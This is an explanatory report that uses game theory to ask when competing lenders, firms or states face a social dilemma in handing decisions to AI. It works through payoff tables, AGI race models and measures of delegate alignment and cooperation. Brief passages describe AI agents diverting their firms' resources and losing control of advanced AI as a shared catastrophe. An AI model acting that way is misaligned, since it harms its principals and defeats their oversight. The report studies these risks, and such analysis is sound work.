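# Delegation to AI as a social dilemma among competing firms, states and individuals

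## Principals, delegates and the games they can find themselves in

Firms, governments and private individuals increasingly let AI systems make decisions that people used to make. When they compete, each may gain by delegating more, while the harm from weaker human oversight falls on all of them. In a social dilemma, each party's own incentives lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could have reached together. Whether competitive delegation to AI is a social dilemma depends on what each party stands to gain. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the usual way to determine this.

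Suppose two lenders compete for the same borrowers. At both, an AI system scores each application and a loan officer reviews the score before any money is lent. Either lender could drop the review and let the system approve loans by itself. It would save the officer's wages and answer applicants in minutes instead of days, which would win some of its rival's customers. But it would also lose the person who might notice a forged payslip, or that the system has begun to misjudge a whole class of borrower. The other lender would bear part of that loss, because if unreviewed loans go bad in large numbers, investors charge every lender in the region more for funds, and regulators tighten the rules for both.

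A and B are invented, but real lenders face this choice now. Upstart, an American lending platform, stated in February 2026 that more than 90% of its loans go through without human intervention on its part. European banks seem more cautious. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which summarises what 13 banks said about themselves, reports that AI supports human credit decisions, though some banks automate decisions on small retail loans. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks credit AI with more accurate scoring, more lending and fewer defaults, but struggle to quantify the benefit. In a survey of 300 banking leaders, described in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026), 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, and 63% would accept a model with little or no transparency if it performed better.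 SAS and Microsoft, which sell this kind of software, took part in the research, and the 2031 figure is only a forecast.

### What a lender hands over

Each lender is a principal, meaning the firm, state or person on whose behalf someone or something decides. The AI system is its delegate (economists would say "agent"). A principal can delegate a decision to the system or retain it, which means leaving it to a human. The distinction is less clear in practice. The ECB found that banks disagree about what a "human in the loop" is, and at some of them the human only explains the decision to a customer who asks. Most models omit these intermediate cases and give each principal two options.

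A lender that delegates loan decisions to an AI no longer requires an officer to review each application before the loan is made. An officer who reads the previous month's approvals instead can report a bad loan but is too late to refuse it. Over time, the lender may also lose the skill of judging applications, since people get worse at it when they stop doing it.

Even a lender with no competitors would face the principal-agent problem, because its delegate may not do what it wants. Hila (2026) points out in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that an AI system departs from its principal's aims through a disposition left by its design and training, and hardly through intention. But a lone lender would both keep the savings and bear the losses from bad loans, so it would have every reason to weigh them properly.

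Rivalry spoils that because fast approval wins customers only from a slower competitor, which makes A's gain depend on what B does. Some of the damage from A's bad loans also falls on B, so A has no reason to count it. A better AI system does not necessarily help. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) prove in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that principals can end up far below the best result open to them even when every delegate pursues its own principal's preferences exactly and without error.

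In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and is not included in the decision's price. When A's unreviewed loans push up B's funding costs, A imposes a negative externality on B.

A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, and that one person's use does not diminish. Investors' confidence in a region's loans is close to a public good for the lenders there, because it lets every lender borrow more cheaply, including one that has sacked its reviewers.

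### Reading a payoff table

Two lenders with two options each can produce four outcomes, and a payoff table has one cell for each. A chooses the row, B chooses the column, and each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are made up and can be read as profits in millions.

| | B retains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A retains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

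If B retains, A gets 3 by retaining and 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 1 by retaining and 2 by delegating. A does better by delegating in both cases, so delegating is A's dominant strategy, an action that is best for a player whatever the others do. B's numbers mirror A's, so B should delegate too.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The top-left cell is not an equilibrium, because A can go from 3 to 4 by switching to delegation. The bottom-right cell is one, because either lender would drop from 2 to 1 by bringing its reviewers back alone. It is the only equilibrium in the game, although both lenders would prefer the top-left cell.

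Game theorists have a shorthand for the four payoffs, which assumes that one action counts as cooperating and the other as defecting. For now, let retaining be cooperation and delegating be defection. Then:

- T, the temptation, is the payoff from defecting while the other player cooperates (4 in the table).
- R, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate (3).
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect (2).
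- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating while the other defects (1).

In a symmetric game like this one, the order of these four payoffs determines which strategies are dominant and which cells are equilibria. Their sizes matter only when adding them up.

### Five games from four payoffs

**Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S).** The table above shows this game. Defecting is the dominant strategy, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the research organisation RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the standard story, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Hila assumes the same order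 of payoffs for people who use AI, with careful checking as cooperation and uncritical delegation as defection, but measures nothing that would confirm it.

The game is a **stag hunt** when R > T > P > S. Suppose investors fund the two lenders cheaply only as long as both review their loans. If only one lender delegates, it now loses more in funding than it gains from new customers.

| | B retains | B delegates |
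|---|---|---|
| **A retains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither action is dominant. The table has two equilibria, one where both lenders retain and one where both delegate, and both lenders prefer the first. But retaining is only safe if the other lender also retains. If A believes that B will retain with probability q, A's expected payoff is 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, from retaining and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from delegating. Retaining is therefore better only when q is above one half. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Each lender needs assurance that the other will retain, but neither gains by delegating if the other retains.

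The game becomes **Chicken** (T > R > S > P) if one careful lender is enough to keep the regional market sound but two careless ones would wreck it.

| | B retains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A retains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each lender does best by doing the opposite of its rival. In each of the two equilibria, one lender delegates and the other keeps reviewing. Both would rather be the one that delegates, but if both delegate, they get the worst outcome. This is the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

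**Deadlock (T > P > R > S).** Suppose the AI system is cheap and better at the job, and the lenders hardly mind the small loss of oversight.

| | B retains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A retains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, delegating is dominant, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma, but both lenders prefer mutual delegation to mutual review. An outsider who saw only that both lenders had sacked their reviewers could not tell which game they were in. The games differ in whether each lender would have earned more had both kept reviewing, and nobody observes that outcome.

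In a **harmony game**, cooperating is the dominant strategy and also produces the best joint outcome. Several payoff orderings fit this description. In the example below, where R > S > T > P, a lender that makes unreviewed approvals loses money and does some damage to its rival.

| | B retains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A retains** | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| **A delegates** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each lender keeps its reviewers out of plain self-interest, and no agreement or regulator has to make it do so.

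Harmony looks like the opposite of deadlock, but the two can be one game under different labels. Go back to the deadlock table and call delegating cooperation. No payoff moves; only the letters do. The 3 that each lender gets when both delegate was P and becomes R, and the 2 from mutual review was R and becomes P. T and S trade places as well, so the order now reads S > R > P > T. Cooperating, which now means delegating, is dominant. It also yields the largest total, 6 against 5 when only one lender delegates and 4 when neither does. That is a harmony game. (Some classifications add that mutual cooperation must be each player's own favourite cell, and this table fails that test, since each lender would most like to be the only one delegating.)

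Calling delegation "defection" therefore does not by itself show that it hurts anybody. The table includes only the lenders' profits, so a game labelled "harmony" because it ends well for both lenders may still end badly for the borrowers the system wrongly turns down.

Three amounts determine which table describes real lenders: how much a lender gains from delegating regardless of what its rival does (b), how much it gains at the rival's expense (r), and how much each loses once both have let oversight weaken (h).

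### A dilemma derived instead of assumed

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, derive a prisoner's dilemma from a model of how firms screen applicants, rather than assuming the payoffs. They develop the model for hiring and name lending as another application. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or buy a ranking from a single vendor that sells the same list to everyone. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than the human evaluators. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

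Under two conditions, using the algorithm can be the dominant strategy for both firms even though both would do better with human evaluators. One is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second therefore benefits from an independent list, because if it shared its rival's list it would have to take the runner-up. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival chose less accurately, because a better candidate may be left.

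The proof starts with an algorithm no more accurate than human evaluators and a rival that uses it. A firm then prefers its own evaluators because their judgments are independent of the rival's. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, the firm does exactly as well when both firms use the algorithm as when it uses humans and only the rival uses the algorithm. But it would do better if both used humans, because a more accurate rival hires better people. Both firms would therefore gain by returning to human evaluators together. If the algorithm improves slightly more, using it becomes strictly dominant, but both firms are still worse off than if they both used humans. The payoffs then follow the order T > R > P > S.

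The result holds only within some range of accuracy. With a near-perfect algorithm, the two firms would hire the two best candidates and no one would have reason to complain. The harm also comes from two firms sharing one list, not from loans going out unreviewed, so the model applies to the lenders only if both buy their scoring from the same place or from systems that make the same mistakes. Even in a real prisoner's dilemma, the loss may be modest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the option to share a technology can do only limited damage to total welfare when firms choose rationally whether to use it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk there, but does not settle the question for other models of monoculture.

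### Where the subject comes from

This section draws on three bodies of work. The first is principal-agent theory, which economists built around relationships where one side acts for the other and knows things the other does not, such as a board and its shareholders or an employee and an employer.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that members of a large group have reason to free-ride, enjoying the common benefit while leaving others to contribute. This temptation grows with the size of the group, so he expected large groups to need some form of compulsion. Elinor Ostrom answered in *Governing the Commons* that real communities often do better than Olson expected. On Hila's reading, this is because their members talk and deal with each other repeatedly, which favours people who return cooperation.

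Research on AI races is more recent, and most of it concerns who builds powerful AI first rather than who hands decisions to it. In an example from Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of getting there first. If either accelerates, both bear the added risk.

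As an illustration, say that arriving first is worth 10 and second 2, and that a careful country facing an accelerating rival has a one-in-four chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from one half to three quarters, which is worth 2. If both countries lose 1 whenever either accelerates, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, a prisoner's dilemma. If they lose 3 instead, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1, a stag hunt. The size of this shared loss therefore determines which game the countries are in, and they might well disagree about it. The same arithmetic would work for lenders, but a lender that drops its reviewers wins some customers this quarter and can lose them again the next, while the model's race ends for good when one country wins. The work on gradual disempowerment is closer to the lenders' case. It describes a slow loss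 of human influence through many ordinary handovers, none of which needs to look like a race.

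## Which payoffs make delegation a race

The small model below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. It divides a lender's payoff into three amounts, b, r and h. A payoff of zero is what a lender gets when every lender keeps its reviewers, so a negative payoff means the lender does worse than that.

A lender that drops its reviewers gets the private gain, b, whatever its rivals do. This gain is the reviewers' wages it saves, minus its losses from bad loans that hurt nobody else. The lender also gets the positional gain, r, from customers who leave a slower rival. The rival loses the same amount, so r cancels out when both are equally fast. With more than two lenders, each one that delegates gains r, and every lender loses r times the share of its rivals that delegate. The shared oversight loss, h, is each lender's loss from more expensive funding and tighter rules once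 all of them have delegated.

Suppose that the damage grows in proportion to the number of lenders that delegate. With n lenders, each one that delegates costs every lender h/n, itself included. Dropping its reviewers therefore changes a lender's own payoff by b + r − h/n, whatever the others do. If all of them delegate, the positional gains cancel and each ends up with b − h. The signs of these two expressions determine the game:

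- When h is below b, delegating is dominant and every lender is better off for it. This is the deadlock game, in which nobody would want the reviewers back.
- When h lies between b and n(b + r), delegating is still dominant, but all the lenders would do better if all retained. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- When h exceeds n(b + r), retaining is dominant, and the lenders need no agreement to keep their reviewers.

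Take two lenders with b = 2, r = 3 and h = 4, in millions.

| | Rival retains | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender retains** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **Lender delegates** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

A lender that delegates alone saves 2, wins 3 from its rival and bears 2 of the damage, for a net gain of 3. Its rival loses 3 in customers and 2 in damage. When both delegate, each saves 2 but loses 4 to damage, for a net loss of 2. With these values of b and r, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when h is between 2 and 10. At h = 1, both lenders would gain 1 by delegating together. At h = 12, a lender would lose 1 by delegating, even counting the customers it won.

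One lender's switch raises its own payoff by 3 but lowers the pair's total by 2. Its rival therefore loses 5, of which 3 goes to the switching lender and 2 is damage. Either effect can cause a dilemma without the other. If the AI system were worse than the officers, so that b was −1, and h were zero, each lender would still switch to win customers, and both would end up 1 worse off.

The economics of automation already has a model of the opposite case, with a shared loss and no positional gain. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Workers who lose their wages buy less from every firm in the sector, so the shared loss is one of demand rather than oversight. A firm saves s on each task it automates and destroys ℓ in demand, which N firms share equally. If all tasks are equally easy to automate, automating everything is dominant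 when s exceeds ℓ/N and harms all the firms when s is below ℓ. These are the conditions above with b = s, h = ℓ and r = 0. Both hold only when s is between ℓ/N and ℓ. The paper's illustrative values fall outside that range, because the saving is 70% of a wage and the lost demand 35%. With those values, the firms' owners would gain by automating together in this all-or-nothing version.

Damage from the AI systems themselves can spread in a similar way. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents divert resources from the firm's own production. Each investor considers their own exposure to that loss but treats its probability as fixed, even though investors' combined investment helps determine it. When the diversion also harms other firms, investors may ignore part of the damage entirely.

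### When one careless lender is enough

So far, two careless lenders have done twice as much damage as one. But in the earlier stag hunt, one was enough to frighten investors, and in chicken it took two to wreck the market. We can keep b = 2 and r = 3, raise h to 6, and vary only whether it takes one careless lender or two to cause the damage.

| When the damage falls on both lenders | T | R | P | S | T − R | P − S | Game |
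|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half when one delegates, all when both do | 2 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 2 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| All of it once anyone delegates | −1 | 0 | −4 | −9 | −1 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| Only when both delegate | 5 | 0 | −4 | −3 | 5 | −1 | Chicken |

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls T − R greed, the motive to exploit a careful rival, and P − S fear, the motive to avoid being careful when the rival is careless. Greed and fear add up to 4 in every row, and the timing of the damage changes only how that total is split between them. A lender in the stag hunt has no reason to move first but a strong reason to follow, while a lender in chicken has a strong reason to move first and a reason not to follow.

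Real damage probably falls somewhere between these extremes. Let f be the fraction of h that both lenders suffer when only one delegates. Greed is then b + r − fh, and fear is b + r − (1 − f)h. With h = 6, both are positive as long as f lies between 1/6 and 5/6, so the prisoner's dilemma does not require the damage to be exactly proportional. With h = 4, every value of f gives a prisoner's dilemma, because b + r is 5, which is more than h. The timing of the damage matters only when h is larger than b + r.

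If the first lender to delegate does all the damage, fear stays at b + r however large the damage h is. So retaining never becomes dominant, and mutual delegation remains an equilibrium even if it ruins both lenders.

Economists have studied such differences since *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) questioned the habit of treating a public good as the sum of what people contribute. The amount available to everyone is set by the smallest contribution under a weakest-link rule and by the largest under a best-shot rule. If oversight is the public good, the stag hunt above follows the weakest-link rule, and chicken follows the best-shot rule. Theory predicts the least free-riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this. However,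 participants in its experiments moved in sequence. A person who can see what the other has contributed does not face the uncertainty that makes a stag hunt difficult, so lenders that decide at the same time may do worse.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) makes nearly the same comparison for a different decision, whether to start a process in which each AI system designs a better one. Each party that goes ahead gains 1, with no positional gain, and causes some expected damage to both parties. If the damage from two such processes adds up, damage of 3/4 from each makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 1/4, both parties gain by going ahead, and at 3/2, restraint is dominant. These results match the model above with b = 1, r = 0 and h equal to twice the damage from one process. But if a second process adds no danger to the first, damage of 3/2 produces a stag hunt instead.

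To explain this stag hunt, Conitzer imagines two tenants in a duplex that may be built of extremely flammable materials. Both like candles, but either would leave them unlit if living there alone. If one tenant lights candles, however, a flammable house will burn down anyway, so the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds the equilibrium in which both light candles crazy and suspects that people could only drift into it, for example if both had always lit tiny, harmless candles and then the shops began to sell only large ones.

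Lenders could drift in the same way if they first stopped reviewing small loans, where little can go wrong, and then carried the habit over to large ones. Hila expects a similar lock-in among people who use AI without checking it. This builds on the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology adoption, which showed that an inferior product can be the better choice for each user once most others have adopted it. In a stag hunt, the drift is at least reversible, since both lenders would prefer to go back to reviewing loans if each could count on the other to do the same.

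A lender still needs to be very confident that its rival will retain, though. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies to AI companies the expected-value test that gave a threshold of one half in the first stag hunt table. With b = 2, r = 3 and h = 6, retaining leaves a lender 1 better off than delegating if its rival also retains, and 5 worse off if its rival delegates. It should therefore retain only if it thinks the probability that its rival will retain is above 5/6. Whenever the first delegator does all the damage, the threshold is (b + r)/h. With the same b and r, raising h to 12 lowers the threshold to 5/12, so a greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain.

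Trust has the opposite effect in chicken, where a lender has less reason to keep its reviewers if it trusts its rival to keep theirs. It should keep them only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is below 1/6.

The two lenders in that game earn more in total when only one delegates than when both retain their officers. The one that delegates earns 5 and the other earns −3, for a total of 2, compared with 0 when both retain. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* likewise finds that in a general version of chicken, a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators for some payoffs. The lenders would do best to agree that one keeps its officers and the other helps pay for them.

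This makes it risky to infer the game from the kind of situation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates with a rival state over drones that can kill without human confirmation. The benchmark treats this as a prisoner's dilemma because a state that goes ahead alone gains a decisive edge. But if one fleet of such drones were enough to create nearly all the danger of an accidental war, and both states feared that war more than they wanted the edge, the same negotiation would be a stag hunt.

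### RAND's race between two countries

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model a race to AGI between two countries, and their model assumes a particular timing of the damage. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country then develops AGI. Two of the model's four quantities are A, the value of AGI to the country that develops it first, and B, its value to the other country. Both are positive.

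If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is somewhere between 0 and 1/2. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers. The two countries also agree about all these values. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives the expected payoffs, which have the same form for both countries:

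| Who accelerates | A country's chance of being first | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 1/2 | (A + B)/2 |
| Only this country | 1 − x | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| Only its rival | x | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Both countries | 1/2 | (A + B)/2 − c |

A country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline raises its chance of being first from 1/2 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from this and loses c. If the rival has already accelerated, following gains the same (0.5 − x)(A − B) with no extra loss, because the country loses c either way. A country should therefore always follow a rival that accelerates, as long as being first is worth more than being second. Whether it should also move first depends on the payoffs.

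The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. If it is below c, Abraham and colleagues call the result a coordination game, and its payoffs are ranked as in a stag hunt.

Subtracting (A + B)/2 from every payoff turns this table into the b, r, h model, with b = 0, r = (0.5 − x)(A − B) and h = c. In this version, both countries bear the full loss as soon as either accelerates. If both accelerate, each ends up c below the baseline, whatever the values of A, B and x.

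That follows from assuming that AGI arrives whatever the countries do and that A and B are the same at either pace. Getting AGI sooner therefore brings no medicines or economic growth that would count in favour of speed. In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c, which would make mutual acceleration the best outcome, but dismiss it as implausible. That is fair if c measures only danger. But a country could believe the danger is serious and still expect a larger benefit from going faster, and the model has no separate term for that benefit. With b included, mutual acceleration is good for both countries whenever b exceeds h. Lenders that save wages from the first day have some b, so the RAND conditions do not apply to them unchanged.

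The stag hunt also depends on the other assumption, that one accelerator causes all of c. In the earlier example, coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and x is 1/4, so r = 2. With c = 3, the countries are in a stag hunt. If each accelerator instead adds 1.5 to the cost that both bear, accelerating gains a country 0.5 whatever its rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, although the total danger when both accelerate is the same. If c rises above 4, each accelerator adds more than 2 and restraint becomes dominant, with no stag hunt in between. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerators were more dangerous than one.

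A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaces the fixed cost with a probability that the winner of the race to superintelligence loses control of it, which is a catastrophe for both sides. Building alone is worth it only when the probability of winning safely times the value of winning exceeds the probability of catastrophe times its badness. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of losing control reaches 10%. The harm from losing the race does not affect this boundary, but it does affect each side's fear, and therefore how much confidence it needs in the other before it is willing to hold back.

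In this version, nothing happens if nobody builds, so building can have value of its own. If the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing and the probability of catastrophe is very low, both sides prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause. RAND's table omits this case. The post also says that restraint could become dominant, but only if the losing side's AI could cause a catastrophe too, so that a second racer added to the danger.

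A newer RAND model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts instead with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding cumulative shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. The larger shared loss has the same effect here as a larger c in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

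### What each quantity changes

Raising either b or r makes delegation more tempting, but only raising b makes it better for the lenders as a group. A higher r increases what a lender gains from delegating alone and what it loses from retaining alone, but does not change the payoffs when both delegate or both retain.

A fall in h is harder to judge. If better AI systems reduced the shared loss from 6 to 4 in the stag hunt above, two lenders that had already dropped their reviewers would each improve from −4 to −2. But two lenders that had trusted each other to keep their reviewers would now be in a prisoner's dilemma. The smaller loss would no longer deter either from dropping its reviewers, and each would fall from 0 to −2.

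*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a milder version of this effect in a model where AI laboratories divide their computing power between research and other uses, including safety. When each unit of safety work becomes 25% more effective, racing laboratories raise the share they devote to research from 50% to 61%. Across the improvements tested, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain. Most of the benefit remains, perhaps because these laboratories can speed up by small amounts, whereas the two lenders have only two options.

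In the table, "a lone delegator's share" is the fraction f, and its effect is given for two lenders with h between b + r and 2(b + r).

| Quantity | Effect when it rises | In the lender example |
|---|---|---|
| Private gain, b | Delegating pays more. Above h, mutual delegation is good for both. | Officers' wages saved, less bad loans that hurt only the lender itself |
| Positional gain, r | Delegating pays more, but mutual delegation is no better than before. | Customers won from a slower rival |
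| Shared oversight loss, h | Mutual delegation becomes worse. Above b, it harms both, and a large enough h can make restraint stable. | Dearer funding and tighter rules after unreviewed loans go bad |
| Number of principals, n | With proportional damage, each bears less of the harm it does, so delegating pays more. | Lenders that depend on the same investors |
| A lone delegator's share of the damage, f | The game moves from chicken through the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt. | How far investors take fright when only one lender stops reviewing |
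| Confidence that the rival will retain, q | Favours retaining in a stag hunt and delegating in chicken. It does not change the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. | What a lender knows about its rival's review desk |
| The slower side's chance of coming first, x | Reduces r, so moving first pays less. | The chance that a borrower chooses the slower lender anyway |

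## How misaligned delegates and failed cooperation combine

So far, each lender's AI system has been a source of savings and bad loans, with no aims of its own. But a delegate can serve its principal badly, which Sourbut and colleagues call a problem of control, and two delegates can deal badly with each other, which they call a problem of cooperation. Their model includes both.

The model consists of two games with the same moves. In the agent game, the delegates choose the moves, and their payoffs represent what they actually pursue. The principal game lists what each combination of moves is worth to the principals, who make no moves themselves. The delegates therefore act only on their own payoffs, even though success is measured only by the principals' payoffs.

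### Two cars and two roads

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a beach road. A car's payoff is 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Their passengers have somewhat different preferences. Each cell lists the first car's or passenger's payoff first.

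| | Second car takes the motorway | Second car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes the motorway** | Cars 3, 3; passengers 2, 3 | Cars 6, 2; passengers 3, 3 |
| **First car takes the beach road** | Cars 2, 6; passengers 4, 6 | Cars 0, 0; passengers 3, 0 |

Taking the motorway is the dominant strategy for both cars. A car that takes it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car does too, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes the beach road. Both cars therefore take the motorway and average 3, although they would average 4 if they split up. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two cars do better on a crowded motorway than on a crowded beach road. To reach the higher average, one car has to take the beach road and get 2 instead of 3, perhaps in return for having the motorway to itself next time.

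The passengers do worse than the cars. They get 2 and 3, when they could have had 4 and 6, the best result for each. Both would get that result if the first car adopted its passenger's preferences, because it would then leave the motorway to the other car. Improving cooperation between the cars without changing their preferences would help less reliably. The cars average 4 whichever of them takes the beach road, but the passengers average 5 if the first car takes it and only 3 if the second does.

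### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues split control and cooperation each into alignment (the delegates' goals) and capability (how well the delegates achieve them). The four resulting measures run from 0 to 1.

Comparing preferences requires a common scale, since a lender has the same preferences whether it counts its profits in pounds or pence. Standardising a player's preferences means listing its payoffs in every outcome, subtracting a central value from each, and dividing by the size of the resulting list. The size is a norm, a mathematical measure of length. In the car example, it is the largest number in the list, ignoring minus signs. Let u be a delegate's standardised list and û its principal's.

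Individual alignment (IA) is the match between a delegate's preferences and its principal's:

IA = 1 − ½ × size of (û − u)

Individual alignment is 1 if a car and its passenger have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. The first car's list differs from its passenger's by at most 4/3, so its individual alignment is 1/3. The second car's list differs from its passenger's by at most 1/3, so its individual alignment is 5/6.

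Individual capability (IC) measures how close a delegate comes to its best reply, given what the others do:

IC = 1 − ε, where ε = (best payoff − achieved payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff)

When the other car is on the motorway, a car can get a payoff of 3 or 2. A car that chooses at random averages 2.5, halfway between the two, so its individual capability is one half.

Collective alignment (CA) is the extent to which the delegates want the same thing as each other. The formula compares each delegate with an imaginary player who cares only about the delegates' total payoff:

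CA = 1 − Σ (mᵢ / Σmⱼ) × size of (μ − uᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the size of delegate i's list before the division, so a delegate with more at stake gets more weight. The imaginary player's list, μ, is the average of the delegates' standardised lists, using the same weights. Each car's list is 2/3 away from μ, so their collective alignment is 1/3.

Collective capability (CC) is the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the delegates secure. Let W* be the highest average payoff they could reach and W(0) their average in the worst Nash equilibrium. W(ε) is the worst average they can settle into when each falls short of its best reply by up to its own ε. Delegates with collective capability CC average at least:

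W(ε) + CC × (W* − W(0))

For cars that make no errors, W(ε) and W(0) are both 3, and W* is 4. Their collective capability is 0 if they always meet on the motorway, 1 if they always split up, and one half if they split up on every other trip.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so progress on one is not evidence of progress on another. Collective capability also measures how well the delegates cooperate but does little to explain their success, since it has the same value whether they cooperate through promises, messages or shared rules.

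### A limit on the principals' loss

The paper's main theorem limits the gap between the best average payoff the principals could have had and the one they get. With n principals, the loss is at most:

(4K/n) × Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + ρ × [W(0) − W(ε)] + ρ × (1 − CC) × [W* − W(0)] + R

The first term is the loss from misalignment. Mᵢ is the size of principal i's payoffs, so the same misalignment causes a larger loss when a principal has more at stake. K is a constant that depends on the choice of norm and equals 1 for the cars.

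The delegates lose W(0) − W(ε) through their individual errors and (1 − CC) × [W* − W(0)] by failing to cooperate. The factor ρ converts these losses from the delegates' scale to the principals'. It lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios Mᵢ/mᵢ.

The remainder, R, arises when the delegates' total weights the principals differently from the principals' own total. Suppose lender A's delegate scores every pound of profit as 10 points and lender B's delegate scores it as 1. A plan that earns A £1 million and costs B £5 million raises the delegates' combined score, so delegates that cooperate perfectly would adopt it. Each delegate has exactly its own lender's preferences, since changing the scale does not alter them, yet the lenders together lose £4 million. R can be zero if Mᵢ/mᵢ is the same for everyone or if all the delegates have the same preferences.

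With ρ set at 2/3, the formula gives the following values for the two cars.

| Source of loss | Contribution to the limit |
|---|---|
| Misalignment of the first car | 1.33 |
| Misalignment of the second car | 1.00 |
| Individual errors | 0 |
| Failure to cooperate | 0.67 |
| Unequal weighting of the passengers | 0.67 |
| **Total** | **3.67** |

The passengers' actual average loss is 2.5. They would lose only 3.5 in the worst outcome, with both cars on the beach road, so the theorem rules nothing out in this example. One reason is the contribution of 1.00 from the second car. That car differs from its passenger only over an outcome that never happens, in which it takes the beach road and the first car takes the motorway. Counting such outcomes makes the limit looser, but Sourbut and colleagues do so deliberately because a delegate's alignment would otherwise depend on how well it and the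 others played.

A companion result works better here. It bounds the gap between W* and the average the delegates would get if they could all have their favourite outcomes at once. The gap is at most (K × Σmᵢ/n) × (1 − CA). Each car's favourite outcome is worth 6, so the gap is 6 − 4 = 2, and the formula also gives 2.

### Perfect control with almost total loss

Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with extreme payoffs to prove that perfect control is not enough. Each principal gets R = 0.99 if both delegates cooperate and P = 0.01 if both defect. If only one defects, its principal gets T = 1 and the other gets S = 0. Delegates that share their principals' preferences exactly and never make a mistake will both defect, so each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. Moving R closer to 1 and P closer to 0 brings the loss arbitrarily close to total.

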